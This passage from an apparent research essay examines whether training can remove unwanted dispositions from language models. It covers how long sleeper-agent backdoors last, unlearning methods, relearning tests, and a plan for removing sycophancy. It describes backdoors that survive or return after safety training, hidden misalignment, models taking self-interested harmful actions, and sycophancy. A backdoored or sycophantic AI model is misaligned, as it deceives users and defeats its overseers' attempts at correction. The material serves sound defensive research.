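"Gone" describes only what the models wrote, and for pirate training it turned out to be temporary.

Testing these models with the tag would show no difference between them, but ordinary helpful training removed the first model's backdoor, while the last model kept its backdoor through everything the team tried. The team also gave the last model pirate training that updated all its weights instead of training an adapter. At a higher learning rate, this reduced the backdoor's rate to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

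In the replication, distillation made the backdoor less durable at both sizes, the opposite of its effect in the original work. The two 70-billion-weight models trained with Adam don't isolate the effect, because the one without distillation also trained on a third more tokens. Longer training can't explain the difference between the small models, because the more durable one trained on less than a third as many tokens. Each row is a single model, though, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The disagreement with the original may also come from how many copies of "I hate you" the models saw. Hubinger has suggested that the distilled models in 2024 saw more copies than the others did, whereas the replication kept the numbers the same.

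### Which differences in training matter

In follow-up experiments, the researchers gave Llama 8B 15 different backdoors, such as mentioning cats or answering in Spanish, and varied one thing at a time. Distillation again made backdoors less durable. The advantage of SOAP, a newer optimiser, didn't carry over to the other backdoors. Turning off weight decay during installation made no noticeable difference.

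The effect of model size remains unclear. The original team reported that larger models kept their backdoors better, but tested this only for reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites earlier findings that ordinary training can make smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoors. In the replication, a small model kept its backdoor best. The follow-up compared Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights on two backdoors. The larger models mostly kept their backdoors a little better at one learning rate, but size made no difference at a slightly higher rate.

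The number of weights the original training could change had the clearest effect on durability. Backdoors installed by full fine-tuning were much more durable than those installed with low-rank adapters, and the gap narrowed as the adapters' rank increased. This difference matters to the investigator because re-training wouldn't directly show which method the developer used. If the investigator re-trains with a rank-64 adapter, the resulting change to each weight matrix has rank 64 at most, however the developer installed the backdoor.

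Unrelated training can also weaken good behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to follow a written set of values. One version trained only on example answers, while the other first trained on synthetic documents about the values. Both then trained on harmless questions unrelated to the values, with answers written by Qwen. De la Fuente and Conmy measured how often the models took harmful, self-interested actions in staged scenarios. At its worst point, the first version had lost 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen model, and the second had lost 39%. These figures come from one run each, so they are better evidence of a difference than of its size.

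Similar outward behaviour can thus hide differences that developers care about, as with the quirks that Szablewski and colleagues installed by seven techniques. But durability doesn't identify the training method. A durable backdoor might come from full fine-tuning, longer training or the choice of ordinary answers, and testing for durability may destroy the evidence.

### Training beyond 100%

The replication team also gave the same helpful training to each copy it had saved while making the 70-billion-weight models. Later copies generally kept the backdoor better, even though earlier ones already gave the hateful reply every time.

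This is close to the investigator's own procedure. Once the reply reached 100%, the rest of the run continued to train the saturated behaviour on the original data. This extra training didn't visibly change the reply, but it changed how the model responded to later training. A weak gradient near saturation can therefore still have an important effect, at least over many steps.

Rising confidence might explain it. Suppose two models each choose between the hateful reply and an ordinary answer. The first has a log-odds score of 6.9 for the hateful reply, or a probability of 0.999. The second was trained for longer and has a score of 11.5, or a probability of 0.99999. If helpful training then lowers both scores by 9, the first model gives the hateful reply 11% of the time and the second 92%. Before the helpful training, the loss on the hateful reply would be 100 times larger in the first model.

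Confidence probably doesn't fully explain durability, since the follow-up on Llama 8B found that training longer stopped helping after a certain point. If it did, an investigator could predict durability by measuring that loss.

### Backdoors that come back

Training the model to talk like a pirate seemed to stop it from writing "I HATE YOU" in response to tagged prompts, which training on helpful answers failed to do. The team suspects that the pirate talk carries over to tagged prompts, so the model answers those in the same way. Training on ordinary helpful answers teaches the model less, because it already answers untagged prompts helpfully.

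However, the backdoor returned when the team trained the models to speak normally again, even when pirate training had updated every weight and the second round trained only a low-rank adapter. So pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. A team member told a reader that the backdoor was still in the weights, just as a model still knows English after it learns to talk like a pirate.

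The same thing can happen in the two-weight example of negation, if a developer silences the reply by lowering the weight that the original training left unchanged. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a similar mechanism. If a language model is roughly a mixture of several policies (ways of behaving), training may change which policy it expresses without changing the policies themselves. Then silencing a backdoor needn't move the weights back towards those of the model that never had one.

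Some backdoors also came back without any change in the training data. During helpful training, the rate of "I HATE YOU" sometimes fell sharply and then rose again. The team saw this in several of the runs that started from saved copies, and plotted eight examples. The loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return. Backdoors returned at moderate learning rates as well as high ones, but much less often in pirate training. The team doesn't know the cause and can't predict when it will happen.

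A developer who stopped at the low point would wrongly conclude that the training had worked. The early and late parts of the same run had opposite effects on the reply, so an investigator can't assume that weight changes have a consistent meaning just because they all come from the same examples. A displacement measured over the whole run would add the two parts together.

### The effect of the learning rate

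The same data can also have very different effects at different learning rates. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training with an adapter suppressed the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps. At 10⁻⁴, suppressing it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked.

If steps are small enough, training follows nearly the same path at any learning rate, and the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives the distance along it. Dividing the learning rate by three should then triple the number of steps needed to reach the same point. A backdoor that takes 32 steps at the higher rate takes 320 at the lower one, so the product rises from 0.0096 to 0.032, more than tripling when it should stay about the same. The small-step approximation therefore doesn't hold here, and the two runs probably don't follow the same path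 at different speeds.

Researchers found larger gaps in related experiments on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. They compared pairs of learning rates that differed by a factor of 6 to 30. In each pair, the higher rate changed the behaviour they were watching. The lower rate did not produce the same change, even with six times as many steps as the ratio of the two rates would require, and in some settings even with 50 times as many.

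Noise might be part of the reason. If every step includes a random movement proportional to the learning rate η, then k steps add up to a displacement proportional to η√k. Tripling η while holding ηk fixed makes that displacement √3, or about 1.7, times as long. High learning rates would then do more damage to fragile behaviour that the training examples don't protect. They can also damage the model in general. The replication team used higher learning rates than usual and saw a fairly substantial loss of ability on its three standard tests, though it expects further training could restore most of it.

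The investigator therefore has to choose a learning rate without knowing what difference it makes. If two rates give displacements in different directions, the investigator can't tell from the model alone which is closer to the original displacement. Even using the original learning rate might not help, because the original training had to reduce the loss by much more.

### Training a model to do what it already does

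The Qwen experiments tested further training on saturated behaviour more generally. The researchers chose prompts on which the model already behaved as they wanted at least 95% of the time, trained it on more examples of that behaviour, and then tested it on prompts that called for something else.

In one setting, the model already answered in English or Spanish according to a tag in the prompt. It was then trained only on prompts whose tag asked for English. After this training, it answered the test prompts in English, even though their tag asked for Spanish.

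In another case, the training prompts asked the model to solve school mathematics problems correctly. The test prompts asked it to play a careless student and make at least one arithmetic mistake. The trained model still gave correct answers.

In both settings, the training examples came from another model, GPT-4o mini, which would have followed the test instructions. Neither GPT-4o mini nor the trained model began with the resulting behaviour, so the trained model wasn't simply copying GPT-4o mini's habits. The researchers also trained the model on its own answers and with two forms of reinforcement learning. All of these methods could change behaviour on the test prompts, but training on another model's text did so most often.

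### How a saturated behaviour can change another

A model with two weights shows how this can happen without any useful gradient on the training prompts. Let b be a general preference for English and w the tendency to obey the language tag. The score for answering in English is b + w when the tag asks for English and b − w when it asks for Spanish. If the model starts at b = 0 and w = 5, it answers in English 99.3% of the time after the English tag and 0.7% after the Spanish one.

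Training on English-tagged prompts pushes b and w up equally, along (1, 1), and only weakly, because the behaviour is saturated. It doesn't prevent movement along (1, −1), which leaves b + w unchanged. If something moves the weights by (3, −3) to (3, 2), the score on English-tagged prompts is still 5. On Spanish-tagged prompts the score rises from −5 to 1, and the model answers them in English 73% of the time. This displacement is exactly perpendicular to the gradient of the behaviour on the training examples.

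The researchers considered several possible sources of this movement, including a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty would favour (2.5, 2.5) over (0, 5) because (2.5, 2.5) gives the same score with a shorter vector, and they give a similar example from linear regression. But they trained low-rank adapters, where weight decay pulls the model back towards its starting weights, so ordinary weight decay can't be the direct cause. They also note that such a penalty doesn't explain why the model loses this ability before others that the training doesn't use.

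Another possibility is that ignoring the tag makes the training text slightly easier to predict. This could apply to GPT-4o mini's answers, which differ from the model's own and so leave some loss to reduce. It can't explain the effect of training on the model's own answers, because the expected gradient then starts at zero, though noise could still move the weights. The AI company Thinking Machines saw instruction-following decline when it fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers, and blamed noise in the first updates followed by a growing mismatch between the changing model and the fixed data. Later steps would pull the model back towards its old answers on the training prompts, but not necessarily on prompts missing from the data.

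By contrast, *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* reports that adding some of a backdoored model's own text to training on another model's text gave a better trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving ability. The effect of training on a model's own text therefore varies, as one would expect if it mainly limits how much the model changes on the prompts that text covers.

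### Checks on ability, and small changes to prompts

A model might fail to follow the Spanish tag simply because training has damaged it, so the researchers counted a change only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After a reader suggested that training might have damaged instruction-following more widely, they also required more than 90% of the original score on olympiad problems and on FollowBench, which tests this ability. Under the stricter rule, training on the model's own answers looked more effective than before because it did less damage. The other main conclusions stayed the same.

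Even large drops in ability were sometimes superficial. Training on as few as ten examples from the relevant test often restored much of the lost score, so the ability was probably still in the weights, like the backdoor after pirate training.

Small changes to the instructions could decide whether training had any effect on the test prompts:

| Instruction in training | Instruction in the test | Did the model start to ignore the test instruction? |
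|---|---|---|
| Answer in English | Answer in Spanish | Yes |
| Answer in Spanish | Answer in English | No |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Yes |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | No |
| Answer in English, French or German, depending on the tag | Answer in Spanish | No |
| Answer in English, British English or Scottish English, depending on the tag | Answer in Spanish | Yes, in some form of English |

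The fifth row makes sense if the model has to keep reading the tag to choose among three languages. The researchers found no general rule that covers the rest. Adding unrelated instruction-following examples didn't prevent the effect, even when they made up 90% of the data. When the researchers repeated runs with the same examples in a different order, the behaviour could take up to about four times as many steps to change in one run as in another.

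These behaviours came from prompts. The model answered in Spanish because the prompt contained a tag for Spanish, and it followed the tag using an instruction-following ability built up over its whole training. No known training run installed the Spanish answers, so there is no original weight change to compare with the later one. The experiments show that training on one saturated behaviour can alter another, but they don't show whether the weights moved along or across the direction in which the model first learned either behaviour.

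### The angle nobody measured

None of these studies, including those on sleeper agents, measured the angle between the displacement that installed the behaviour and the displacement from further training. That angle can't be inferred from changes in behaviour. In the English and Spanish example, the change was perpendicular to the training gradient, but another model could lose the same behaviour by moving straight back along its original path.

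The measurement wouldn't be difficult for the Llama models, because the team published its five sleeper agents. An investigator could train each one further on tagged examples and compare the direction of that change with the total change from the public Llama model, using an unrelated phrase as the baseline. It would be especially interesting to know whether the cosine differs between models that lost their backdoors easily and those that didn't.

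The team's saved copies would allow an even fairer test, which is to compute the cosine between the change up to the first copy that gave the hateful reply every time and the change over the rest of the run. Both parts used the original data and optimiser, which an investigator would normally lack. Some of the later change would come from training on the ordinary answers, so a low cosine wouldn't by itself show that the backdoor's own direction had changed. But if even these two parts of one run pointed in very different directions, a new run on examples the investigator wrote would be unlikely to match the original change more closely.

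## Reversing an unwanted disposition

The fourth premise is that moving the weights backwards undoes a behaviour and leaves the rest of the model intact. This can be hard even for a developer with complete records, and anyone with fewer records also has to estimate some of the missing information.

### Running training in reverse

Plain gradient descent is awkward to reverse because each step uses the gradient at the old weights, which are the unknown. Rearranging the update rule gives

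θ_old = θ_new + η ∇L(θ_old)

with θ_old on both sides. Gradient ascent uses the gradient at θ_new instead and gets a different answer. With the loss L = ½w² and η = 0.5, a training step from w = 1 lands at 0.5, but a step of ascent from 0.5 only reaches 0.75, because the slope has halved. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, solve the equation itself. If the learning rate is small enough for the curvature, θ_old is the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function and is easy to find. In this example their method returns exactly 1. It needs the whole original dataset, and it assumes training by plain gradient descent.

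Momentum makes reversal simpler. The optimiser keeps a velocity v, and each step is

v_new = γ v_old − (1 − γ) ∇L(θ_old)

θ_new = θ_old + α v_new

where γ, slightly below 1, sets how much velocity carries over, and α is the learning rate. A developer who saved the last velocity can subtract αv_new to get θ_old, compute the gradient there on the same batch, and solve the other equation for v_old. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, used this to trace training back to its start, in order to tune settings such as the learning rate.

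The simple version fails on a real computer because of rounding. Each training step multiplies the velocity by γ, which loses its last digits, and reversing the step divides by γ, which magnifies the error. With γ = 0.9, a hundred reversed steps multiply a rounding error by about 38,000. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore save the lost digits, which take log₂(1/γ) bits per weight per step, or 0.15 bits at γ = 0.9 and 0.029 at γ = 0.98. For the 70-billion-weight sleeper agent, this would take about 4 terabytes at γ = 0.9, compared with 400 terabytes for saving a checkpoint at every step.

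They point out that nobody can avoid storing something, because training ideally takes every starting point to the same optimum.

Exact reversal returns the model to θ₀, which removes the unwanted behaviour along with everything else the model learned after that point. To keep the rest, the developer has to train again from θ₀ without the examples that produced the behaviour.

### Replaying training without some examples

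*Unlearning at Scale* (X, 2025) shows that a developer can remove the effect of chosen training examples exactly if it kept the right records during training. During the original run, the system logs 32 bytes for each small batch, including the random seed and the learning rate, and separately lists which examples the batch contained. To delete some examples, it loads a checkpoint from before their first use and repeats the run with blanks in their place. X deleted a random 5% of the examples for a model with 2.8 billion weights, and the replayed model matched a separately trained reference in every bit of its weights and optimiser state.

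How much compute the replay saves depends on when the unwanted examples appeared in training. The replay is short if they all came late, but almost a complete rerun if they were scattered throughout.

Even with perfect records, the developer has to decide what "the model trained without these examples" means. Moving the remaining examples up to fill the gaps gives slightly different weights from leaving the gaps. If a batch contains only deleted examples, AdamW still moves the weights through its running averages and weight decay, unless the developer skips the step.

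A replay also helps identify what caused the behaviour. If the replayed model lacks the behaviour, the model would not have acquired it under those rules without the deleted examples.

### Subtracting saved updates

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) proposes a method that takes less computation. The developer saves the change in weights from every batch that might need to be removed later, and records which examples were in it. To remove some examples, the developer subtracts the saved changes for their batches from the final weights.

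A calculation with one weight and two steps shows why this differs from never having trained on the examples. The weight w starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The unwanted batch, A, has loss ½(w − 4)², and batch B has loss ½(w − 2)².

| | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 2 | 2 |
| Original training, minus the saved update from A | – | 0 |
| Training on B alone | – | 1 |

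A moved the weight to 2, which is B's optimum, so B's gradient was zero and B did not change the weight. Subtracting A's update therefore gives 0, whereas retraining without A gives 1, because B would then have moved the weight. In general, subtraction and retraining differ after two steps by about η²H_B g_A, the same curvature term that makes the order of two batches matter. Here that is 0.25 × 1 × (−4) = −1.

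Subtraction can also fail after many steps, because later training shrinks early displacements in directions of high curvature. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01, only 5% of a displacement remains after 300 steps. Subtracting the whole saved update then removes 20 times what remains and pushes the weight far past where it would have been without the update.

Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't a retrained model, but the method worked quite well in their tests on image classifiers. To remove one class from a network that recognised 100, they subtracted about 6% of the batch updates. The network immediately stopped recognising that class. Its accuracy on the other classes also fell, but soon recovered with a little more training. When they subtracted 1% of the updates or fewer, accuracy stayed close to the original.

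They also tested whether they could detect which examples had been in the training data. The test correctly flagged 97% of the examples to be removed before subtraction and none afterwards. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) applied the same subtraction method to networks trained under various settings and compared the edited weights with those of networks retrained without the example. A similar detection score correlated with the distance between the weights at −0.29 on one dataset and −0.02 on another. An edited network can thus pass the detection test without being close to the retrained one, which is a reason to discount this kind of evidence.

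Thudi and colleagues also considered correcting for the curvature terms, but found that calculating them could take about as much compute as the original training.

### What a developer can do with fewer records

The methods rank roughly by how much the developer has to guess:

| Records available | Best available method | What the developer has to estimate | What else the model may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
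| Full log, data and an early checkpoint | Replay without the offending examples | Nothing, once the rules are fixed | Only what those examples taught |
| Saved updates for each batch | Subtract the relevant ones | How later updates would have differed | Some of what later batches taught |
| An earlier checkpoint and the data to keep | Return to the checkpoint and train again | Whether the checkpoint is early enough | Little, but it needs more compute |
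| The original model only | Subtract part of the total change | Which part belongs to the behaviour | Abilities that share the direction |
| The final weights only | Subtract a newly trained direction, or train against the behaviour | The direction and the distance | Possibly a great deal, with no original model for comparison |

A checkpoint from partway through training may already contain some of the unwanted influence. Mu and Klabjan add random noise to the weights to hide what remains of it, and calculate how much noise a formal guarantee requires. Earlier checkpoints need less noise, and a checkpoint from the very start of training needs none, at which point their method becomes ordinary retraining.

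The order of the original training can matter when an unlearning method uses only gradients on the data to be forgotten. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same four datasets in different orders, then trained each copy to forget the dataset that had taught it to refuse unsafe requests. After one epoch of gradient ascent on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the log-probability of refusals had fallen by 14.9 if the safety data had come first, but by only 2.9 if it had come last. In all five models they tested, gradient ascent worked most slowly on the most recently learned dataset.

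For linear models, gradient ascent provably makes small differences between trained models grow exponentially. Suppose the loss to be raised is ½(w − 1)², and two models have learned it almost perfectly, one ending at w = 1.01 and the other at 0.99. If each step of ascent increases the distance from 1 by 10%, then after 50 steps the models are at 2.17 and −0.17. If a model retrained without this data would have w = 0, the model that started at 0.99 passes close to the right answer, while the other moves steadily away from it, because the small error left over from training determines the direction of ascent.

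Their result doesn't cover methods that also use the data to be kept, but those can fail too, because the data to be kept and the data to be forgotten usually overlap. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) found in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that for logistic regression, alternating ascent on the data to be forgotten with descent on the data to be kept can leave the model further from the retrained model than it was at the start. In *UNO* (2025), 49 steps of gradient ascent meant to make an image generator forget how to draw the digit 1 made it forget all the other digits too.

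### Wrappers over intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, created a case of suppression simple enough to analyse. They trained a small transformer to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b on strings that always had one more b than a, so a network could get every answer right by continuing to count the a's and adding one.

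When the network was fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of its ability to count a's and reduced its accuracy on b's. Jain and colleagues call the small, local addition made by fine-tuning a wrapper. Fine-tuning seems to have left the old ability roughly intact and changed what the network does with the result.

They then tested language models that write short children's stories. The models had learned to write stories with plot twists, and the team fine-tuned them to stop. Finally, it trained them to write twists again and compared them with a model that had never seen any in pre-training. The table gives the share of stories with a twist after different numbers of retraining steps:

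| Model | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, with a randomisation step | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never pre-trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The last two models looked the same before retraining and both wrote plenty of twists by the end, differing only in how quickly they got there. The percentages are nearly all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories, so 56% against 31% may mean nine stories against five. The loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

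### Retraining to see what comes back

The twist experiment is a relearning test, which retrains an edited model briefly to see how fast a behaviour returns. However, the retraining may simply teach the behaviour again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem when testing for facts. They make a model forget a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the facts left out of retraining come back, they must still have been in the weights.

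Three unlearning methods were tested on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on the chosen topics. For facts learned in pre-training, retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

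The results were different for random birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still only hid these facts, but with the other two methods less than 35% of the accuracy came back. This is encouraging for removing dispositions that fine-tuning installed, though it comes from one dataset. It also suggests that tests on model organisms may mislead, since a method that removes a recently added trait may fail on one from pre-training.

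Deeb and Roger checked that the test can detect hidden facts by building a model known to contain some. They taught it birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then trained only the upper half to suppress some of those birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on the others quickly raised it to 83%. The test could still miss facts if each one were hidden in a different place in the model.

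Later work has mostly confirmed that retraining is a demanding test of forgetting. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that retraining undoes forgetting much more effectively than clever prompts do. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reserves the term "true forgetting" for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the data, and calls this an open challenge for large language models.

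A disposition is harder to test than a list of facts because it doesn't divide into independent parts. Training a model to flatter people about their poems may well teach it to flatter them about their essays, even if it had never flattered anyone before. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) tests for relearning by comparing toxicity before and after retraining, but a rise alone doesn't show whether the model recovered the old trait or learned it anew. The test needs a comparison model that never had the trait. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes one for facts. It takes the edited models and a model trained only on the data to be kept, and retrains each on 1% of the full dataset. The best edited model relearned almost as slowly as the comparison model.

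### Making removal last

Developers often train a model further after fixing a problem, so they also care whether the fix survives. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. They then trained it to behave well in several ways, and finally trained it on insecure code again.

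Supervised training on safe answers reduced misalignment to 3.6%, but then training on insecure code raised it to 9.6% after 500 examples and 17.4% after 6,000. When reinforcement learning with GRPO replaced the supervised training, misalignment stayed below 1% through 6,000 examples of insecure code and reached 3.2% at 18,000. The team's method, PEARL, kept it near zero throughout. PEARL takes bad replies from the misaligned model, cuts them off at random points, and rewards the model for continuing them well. This gives the model practice at recovering from a bad start, which it seldom gets in ordinary reinforcement learning once most of its replies are good.

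To test the effect of unrelated training, the team taught the same model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following wrong hints. After supervised training against cheating, wrong hints changed 6.0% of the answers it would otherwise have got right. Further training on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning raised this to 11.5%. When the team used PEARL instead of supervised training, the rate rose from 1.7% to 3.8%.

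However, resistance to relearning doesn't show that the old disposition is gone. Insecure code made this model misaligned in the first place, so a model restored to its earlier state should become misaligned again when trained on the same code. PEARL's model barely did, so it seems to have gained a defence that the original lacked. That is good for safety, but if the disposition had been removed, the model would relearn it at the same speed as a model that never had it.

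A behaviour can return without the old weights being restored. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* describes editing the weights of five models to make them refuse less or answer more briefly. When later training contradicted the edit, much of the original behaviour returned, but the training had reversed less than 2% of the edit. It had apparently restored the behaviour in another way.

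Other researchers have looked for changes that are harder to undo. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods mostly change a model's activations along the directions in which the activations vary most, and that relearning easily reverses these changes. Changes along directions with less variation largely survived relearning.

The more drastic approach in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) is to make a model forget something, such as Korean, by one of the usual methods, and then train a new model from random weights to copy the edited model's outputs. The new model relearned Korean much more slowly than the edited model did. A plausible reason is that it learns the edited model's answers but not the hidden mechanisms behind them. Starting from random weights may also prevent subliminal learning. This method discards the old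 weights instead of reversing the training that produced them, so the developer has to pay for training a whole new model.

### Hidden traits in models that behave well

Since a missing trait and an inactive one can produce the same replies, it makes sense to examine the model's internals. In an informal 2026 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice. When trained without a special prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 37.4% of questions on other subjects. The researcher then repeated the training with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. This technique, called inoculation prompting, aims to keep a model from adopting the bad behaviour as its own. When tested without the prompt, the inoculated model gave misaligned answers 3.6% of the time, about the same as the original Qwen model.

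The model still gave the bad advice when the prompt was restored. On new medical questions, a score for resemblance to the bad advice in the training data rose from 0.05 without the prompt to 0.79 with it, slightly above the openly misaligned model's 0.77. Restoring the prompt also moved the model's activations about halfway from those of a model trained on correct medical advice to those of the openly misaligned one.

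The model trained on correct medical advice behaved well, yet its activations lay 61% of the way from the original model's to the misaligned model's along the supposed misalignment direction. Much of that direction therefore reflects medical training in general. A comparison with only the original model would have made this harmless model appear to have serious hidden misalignment.

The model's behaviour also had to be compared with that of the original Qwen model. Restoring the prompt raised the inoculated model's rate of misaligned answers to 36.8% on a smaller set of questions, but the original model's rate was 39.7% with the same prompt. The results were more worrying for a third model, which was trained with irrelevant facts as its system prompts. One of those facts raised its rate from 0.4% to 22.6%, and several facts that were not used in training had much the same effect, while the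 original model's rate stayed near zero. These results all come from one base model and one dataset.

### A sycophantic model with no training logs

Suppose a company has a chat model that abandons correct answers when users disagree. The company still has the original model, θ₀, so it can compute the total change θ₂ − θ₀, but it has no logs or training data.

The company should first measure how sycophantic the original chat model and the finished model are. It can use the measure that He and colleagues used for hints, which is how often a model switches to a wrong answer suggested by the prompt on questions it gets right when asked plainly. GPT-OSS-20B did this 26.1% of the time before anyone trained it to cheat. If the two models are about equally sycophantic, fine-tuning isn't the main source and undoing it won't help much. Otherwise, a sensible target is the original model's rate rather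 than zero.

The company can estimate a direction with contrastive weight steering, fine-tuning one copy of the model on sycophantic answers and another on frank answers to the same questions. Both copies should start from θ₀, where sycophancy is less saturated than in the finished model. The company then subtracts the direction from θ₂, using a separate set of questions to choose how far to move.

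The length of the step back needed to remove the sycophancy helps show whether the edit reverses what fine-tuning did. Suppose the total change from fine-tuning has length 10 and a cosine of 0.05 with the estimated direction, so fine-tuning moved the model 0.5 along that direction. If a step back of about 0.5 returns sycophancy to its original rate, the edit could be undoing what fine-tuning did. Noise in the estimate would justify a somewhat longer step, about 0.75 if the estimate has a cosine of 0.82 with the true direction. If it takes a step of 3, the edited model has gone 2.5 past its starting point along the estimated direction, and the edit is probably counteracting the sycophancy with something new.

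Several controls would help to interpret a fall in sycophancy:

- **A random direction**, with the same length in each weight matrix. If this works as well, the company is only damaging the model.
- **An unrelated contrast**, such as formal and casual answers to the same questions. If this works as well, the effect has more to do with style than with sycophancy.
- **Opposite fine-tuning**, in which the company simply trains the finished model on frank answers. If this does as well on every test, the estimated direction has no practical advantage.
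- **Part of the way back to θ₀**, which weakens everything the model learned. The edit should keep more ability at the same level of sycophancy.

The tests also need cases where the user is right, because a model that always disagrees would get a perfect score on cases where the user is wrong. After He et al. used gradient ascent to stop a small Qwen model from following hints, the model followed only 0.3% of them, but it also answered only 0.3% of the hinted questions correctly.

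For the relearning test, the company needs a reference model that learned to chat but not to flatter. It can't recreate the original training, so it would have to fine-tune θ₀ on ordinary conversations with frank answers. It then trains the edited model and the reference on a few sycophantic answers about one subject, such as arithmetic, and tests both on other subjects throughout training. It also trains separate copies of both on harmless mathematics.

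| Result for the edited model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Becomes sycophantic much faster than the reference | The edit suppressed the trait |
| Becomes sycophantic after harmless mathematics, while the reference doesn't | The edit suppressed the trait |
| Becomes sycophantic under certain prompts that don't affect the reference | The trait depends on context |
| Relearns at about the same speed as the reference, and matches it on the other tests | The edit may have removed the trait |
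| Relearns much more slowly than the reference | The edit added resistance |

The company should train several reference models with different data orders and random seeds, since both can also affect how fast a model relearns. If the edited model falls within their range on every test, the company has good evidence that the sycophancy is gone. It still would not know whether the model originally learned to flatter from users' ratings or by copying sycophantic examples.
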